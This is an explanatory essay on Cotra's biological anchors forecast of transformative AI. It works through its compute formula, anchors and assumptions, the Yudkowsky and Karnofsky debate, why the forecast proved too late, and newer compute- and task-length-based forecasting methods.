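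A larger network also needs more training examples. From theory and experiments, Cotra estimated that the number of examples grows with the number of parameters to the power of 0.8, so a network ten times as large needs about 6.3 times as many. The full formula is

training compute = operations per subjective second × horizon × 1,700 × parameters^0.8.

The horizon is the length of one example in subjective seconds. It is how long the system has to run before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. A program that predicts the next word gets its answer at once, while one that learns to run a company might have to wait years. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the formula gives

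10¹⁶ × 32 × 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10³² FLOP.

Cotra used a range of values for each term instead of these single values, and her median for short horizons was lower, about 10³¹.

#### How long one example has to be

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and allowed anything from one second to 32 years. Her reason to expect a long one was that transforming the economy would probably require a system that learns new skills about as efficiently as people do. Ordinary training is far less efficient. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 3,000 years to read. People may learn quickly because evolution selected for it over many generations, each lasting months or years. Training a network to learn that well might then require examples of similar length.

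Developers have several ways to shorten the horizon. They can reward a system for sensible intermediate steps, as adults praise children for doing homework long before it benefits them. They can also train it on short pieces of reasoning and have it combine them into longer ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota beat human players after training with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty.

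If training mixes short and long examples, their average length depends heavily on the proportions. Suppose 80% of the examples last one second, 80% of the rest last ten seconds, and so on up to 32 years. The average is 15 minutes. If the share at each step is 20% instead of 80%, the average is 4.4 years.

#### Six anchors and a date

Cotra split the horizons into three groups and added three other ways of estimating the training compute. She called all six "anchors" and gave each a weight.

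| Anchor | Basis | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation a brain does while growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Formula, with examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Formula, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Formula, with examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Formula, with examples of up to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
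| Evolution | Computation done by all animals since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The other 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

At Cotra's price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the median compute requirement under her medium-horizon hypothesis would have cost $300 quadrillion in 2020, thousands of times what the world produces in a year. Her forecast date depends on how fast that cost falls and how fast budgets grow. According to Epoch AI's guide, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the required compute every two to three years and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. These assumptions gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and Cotra rounded her median to 2050.

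### The lifetime and evolution anchors

The lifetime anchor treats growing up as the brain's training run. Cotra assumed that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

For the association cortex alone, the central case of 2.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The low and high cases give 9 × 10²¹ and 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

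Cotra didn't think 10²⁴ would be enough and raised it about a thousandfold. AI systems already needed far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime, and babies may be born with a grasp of faces, language and physics that a network has to learn. She also cited Christiano's finding that human inventions typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts, which is relevant because training a network is more like manufacturing it than running it day to day.

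Even the raised figure seemed too low to her, because if so little compute were enough, some rich company would probably have paid for it already. She ruled out anything below 10²³ and reduced the probability of anything up to 10²⁷, which pushed the median to 10²⁸.

The evolution anchor counts the search that produced the brain as well. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one had roughly the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm, at 10⁴ FLOP/s. Neurons appeared some 600 million years ago, or about 10¹⁶ seconds:

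10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

This is a very loose upper limit. Most of those worms weren't our ancestors, and Cotra notes that the size of an animal population depends on how many its surroundings can support, not on how many it takes to evolve intelligence. Training can also be far more efficient than evolution. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned to play the strategy game StarCraft at a professional level, and by Cotra's figures its entire training took less computation than animals do in a single second.

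### How large training runs have become

By the usual rule, GPT-3's training took

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

According to Epoch AI's guide, training Google's PaLM in 2022 took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the unadjusted lifetime anchor. PaLM wasn't close to human-level AI, so Cotra was right that 10²⁴ FLOP wouldn't be enough with the methods of the time.

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is 1,600 times as much as GPT-3 took five years earlier, which works out to growth of about 4.4-fold a year. Developers have published few figures since then. If the compute used in the largest training runs has kept growing by even 3.6-fold a year, it has now reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is 3,000 times the unadjusted lifetime anchor, but the evolution anchor is still more than 10¹³ times larger than these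 runs.

Cotra's medians assume the algorithms of 2020, so a fair comparison has to give today's runs credit for better ones. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year for six years, the largest runs now do the work of

3 × 10²⁷ × 3⁶ ≈ 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP

with 2020 methods. This is 200 times Cotra's lifetime median and a fifth of her short-horizon median. Systems trained at about this scale now prove famous theorems, though they still learn poorly on the job. If they are close to human-level AI, the anchors that did best are the two cheapest, to which Cotra gave a combined weight of 25%.

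Cotra had also said that the lifetime anchor would most plausibly be correct if a machine needed only 10¹¹ or 10¹² operations per subjective second and could learn from very short examples. She thought the first condition quite unlikely, because engineers would have to design something much more efficient than the brain. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest recent open model, does about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. At roughly five tokens per subjective second, that comes to about 10¹² operations, a ten-thousandth of what Cotra expected.

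Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* estimated in 2024 that supplies of power, chips and data would allow training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. Developers would have to invest hundreds of billions of dollars to reach that scale.

### How much the brain estimate moves the date

"Effective compute" combines growth in the compute used for training with growth in the efficiency of algorithms. A tenfold cut in the training compute required brings the date forward by one or two years, depending on how fast effective compute grows each year:

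3.6-fold growth: log 10 / log 3.6 ≈ 1.8 years

10.7-fold growth: log 10 / log 10.7 ≈ 1.0 year.

The lower rate is roughly what Cotra's forecast assumed, and the higher one is a later estimate of what happened.

A smaller brain estimate can have a larger effect than this because it enters Cotra's formula twice. A machine that does a tenth as many operations per second also has a tenth as many parameters in her model, and so needs fewer training examples. Training compute is then proportional to

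brain FLOP/s × (brain FLOP/s)^0.8 = (brain FLOP/s)^1.8.

A tenfold cut in the brain estimate reduces training compute by a factor of 10^1.8, or about 63. That moves the date 3.2 years earlier at the lower growth rate and 1.7 years earlier at the higher. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that training data should grow roughly in proportion to parameters. The exponent relating data to parameters would then be about 1 instead of 0.8, and the same cut would reduce compute by a factor of about 100.

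The table applies both versions of the calculation to the main uncertainties in the brain estimate.

| Cut in the brain estimate | Years earlier if only operations fall (3.6-fold / 10.7-fold growth) | Years earlier if training data fall too (3.6-fold / 10.7-fold growth) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold: association cortex instead of cortex and cerebellum | 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.9 / 0.5 |
| 11-fold: prefrontal cortex instead of cortex and cerebellum | 1.9 / 1.0 | 3.4 / 1.8 |
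| 100-fold: 1 operation per synaptic event instead of 100 | 3.6 / 1.9 | 6.5 / 3.5 |
| 1,000-fold: low case instead of high case | 5.4 / 2.9 | 9.7 / 5.2 |

The last column is the better guide for the first two rows, because leaving out tissue removes synapses and therefore parameters. The middle column is the better guide for the other two rows. The brain has the same number of synapses whether a synaptic event takes 1 operation or 100, so there is no clear reason for the machine to need fewer parameters or less data. Cotra's formula reduces both anyway, because it ties the number of parameters to operations per second.

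The horizon length affects the forecast more than any of this. Cotra's medians for short and long horizons differ by a factor of 10⁷, a gap that takes almost 13 years to cover at the lower growth rate and about seven at the higher. On her assumptions, knowing exactly how many synapses thought requires would still leave the date uncertain by a decade or so.

### Whether machines use resources as brains do

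Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole approach. His main objection is that a machine doesn't use computation the way a brain or evolution does, so the amount either used is very weak evidence of how much a machine will need. He cited Moravec's forecast as an earlier example of the same mistake. He also pointed out that forecasters habitually place AI about thirty years away, as Cotra's median did.

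Yudkowsky's second argument is that a moderately larger computer can't always make up for missing methods. If the compute needed for a task halves every few years, researchers in 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program of 2016, by using 8 to 16 times as much compute. But they were only beginning to work out how to train networks with many layers, so the extra compute wouldn't have been enough. He expected further discoveries of new methods to bring human-level AI sooner than Cotra's median.

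Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targeted assumptions Cotra hadn't made. Her report neither assumes that developers will build transformative AI by training one enormous network nor treats the year when they could afford to do so as a complete forecast. Epoch AI's guide similarly describes that date as a "soft upper bound", because training a single huge network is a brute-force method and a cleverer one could work sooner.

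Karnofsky describes the report fairly in his reply. But if the date is only a soft upper limit, readers can't learn much from it about how soon human-level AI might come, which is what most of them wanted to know.

Later events support part of Yudkowsky's objection. Today's models have far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses and train on far more text than anyone could read, so they use resources very differently. But it isn't clear that the discovery he expected brought the date forward. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) attributes most of the progress to larger training runs and steadily improving algorithms. The main exception is the arrival in 2024 of models that reason at length before answering, which Alexander doesn't consider a big enough change to count as a new paradigm. He concludes that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier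 date, although existing methods succeeded before any replacement appeared.

### What went wrong with the forecast

By early 2026, most forecasts that Alexander knew of fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 in 2022. In 2023, Tom Davidson published an update of her model that accounted for AI speeding up AI research, with a median of 2043.

Alexander attributes most of the error to underestimating algorithmic progress. He relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the growth rates in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of compute, but they expected algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI's figure was 200%, a threefold improvement. Compute itself grew 3.6-fold a year, and with the algorithmic gains, effective compute grew 10.7-fold. The forecasters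 had expected effective compute to grow only 3.6-fold a year from hardware, spending and algorithms together.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Cotra's medium-horizon median, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, is 10¹¹ times what GPT-3 took in 2020, so effective compute had to grow by eleven orders of magnitude:

3.6-fold growth: 11 × 1.8 ≈ 20 years, or about 2040

10.7-fold growth: 11 × 0.97 ≈ 11 years, or about 2031.

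Cotra's own date was later than 2040 because she expected growth to slow as spending, prices and algorithms approached their limits. Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model and got 2030.

Cotra had relied mainly on one study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet's 2012 performance with 44 times less training compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because nobody could work directly on reducing the compute needed to train it until someone had built it. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

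One commenter on Astral Codex Ten doubts that this was an innocent mistake. He or she suspects that social pressure had more or less settled the answer in advance, and that with a faster rate for algorithms, Cotra would have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. Someone pointed out in reply that Hernandez and Brown's study was the only suitable one at the time, and that even rounding its result up would have given a date much too late. The rough calculation above supports this, since using the study's rate unchanged moves 2040 only to about 2037. The first commenter answered that when Cotra shortened her forecast in 2022, she gave about five reasons, and none of them was simply faster algorithms. That shows the model could have produced an earlier date, but it isn't evidence about her motives.

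Changing the required compute has much the same effect as changing the growth rate. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replaced Cotra's estimate of the required compute with his own, kept her other inputs, and got a median of around 2030. At 3.6-fold growth, the rough calculation gives 2030 if the required compute is about 10²⁹ FLOP instead of 3 × 10³⁴. Alexander's diagnosis is therefore one of at least two that fit. The growth rates have the advantage that Epoch AI could measure them, while nobody can yet measure the required compute.

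#### The efficiency penalty

David Schneider-Joseph pointed out a separate problem with Cotra's penalty for inefficient algorithms, in a comment that Alexander reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had looked at comparisons between technology and nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, to estimate how far human designs fall short of the brain. These suggested that 2020 AI designs would be about 300 times worse than the brain, give or take a factor of ten, but her final model used a penalty of only ten.

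Schneider-Joseph objects that most of these comparisons don't depend on the state of AI in 2020. They would give nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, even though AI algorithms keep improving. Since the rest of the model counts improvements from 2020, an error in the starting point shifts the forecast date. Using a penalty of 300 instead of ten would multiply the training compute by about 450 and delay the date by 4.8 years at 3.6-fold annual growth. This delay is longer than the largest shift from the choice of brain tissue.

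Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this. It is a good criticism. Current models use few operations, which suggests that the true penalty may even be less than one. If so, they are already more efficient than the brain, at least at the tasks they do well.

### Forecasts that no longer start from the brain

Forecasters have since found ways to estimate the required compute without counting synapses. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* keeps Cotra's structure, with separate estimates for investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, but replaces the anchors with scaling laws, which describe how a language model's predictions improve with training. As these improve, a judge needs a longer passage to tell the model's writing from a person's. The method calculates how much training would make the two indistinguishable over passages as long as a demanding piece of work,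 such as a scientific paper, and treats the result as an upper limit on the training compute needed to do that work.

Other forecasts skip training compute and extrapolate from the length of task that AI can complete. The research group METR measures this by how long the same task takes a skilled person. In February 2026 Astral Codex Ten described AI systems as close to handling tasks that take a day. A comment under the article put the length at about six hours and said that it was doubling every five months. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, guessed that AI would need to handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development. For one month of work, or 160 hours, the calculation is

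log₂(160 / 6) ≈ 4.7 doublings, 4.7 × 5 months ≈ 24 months,

which points to early 2028. Nothing in it depends on the number of neurons or synapses in a brain. It depends instead on whether the trend continues and whether the tasks METR uses, mostly in software, are typical of other work.

Models descended from Cotra's, such as Davidson's, still need a figure for the compute required, and brain counts give a plausible range for it. The measured growth rates determine how much an error in that range matters. Brain counts have also served as a milestone. In his Cold Takes summary of Cotra's report, Karnofsky expected AI models to reach a size comparable to the human brain for the first time in roughly the next decade. By parameter count, the largest recent open model is still about 70 times smaller than the brain.
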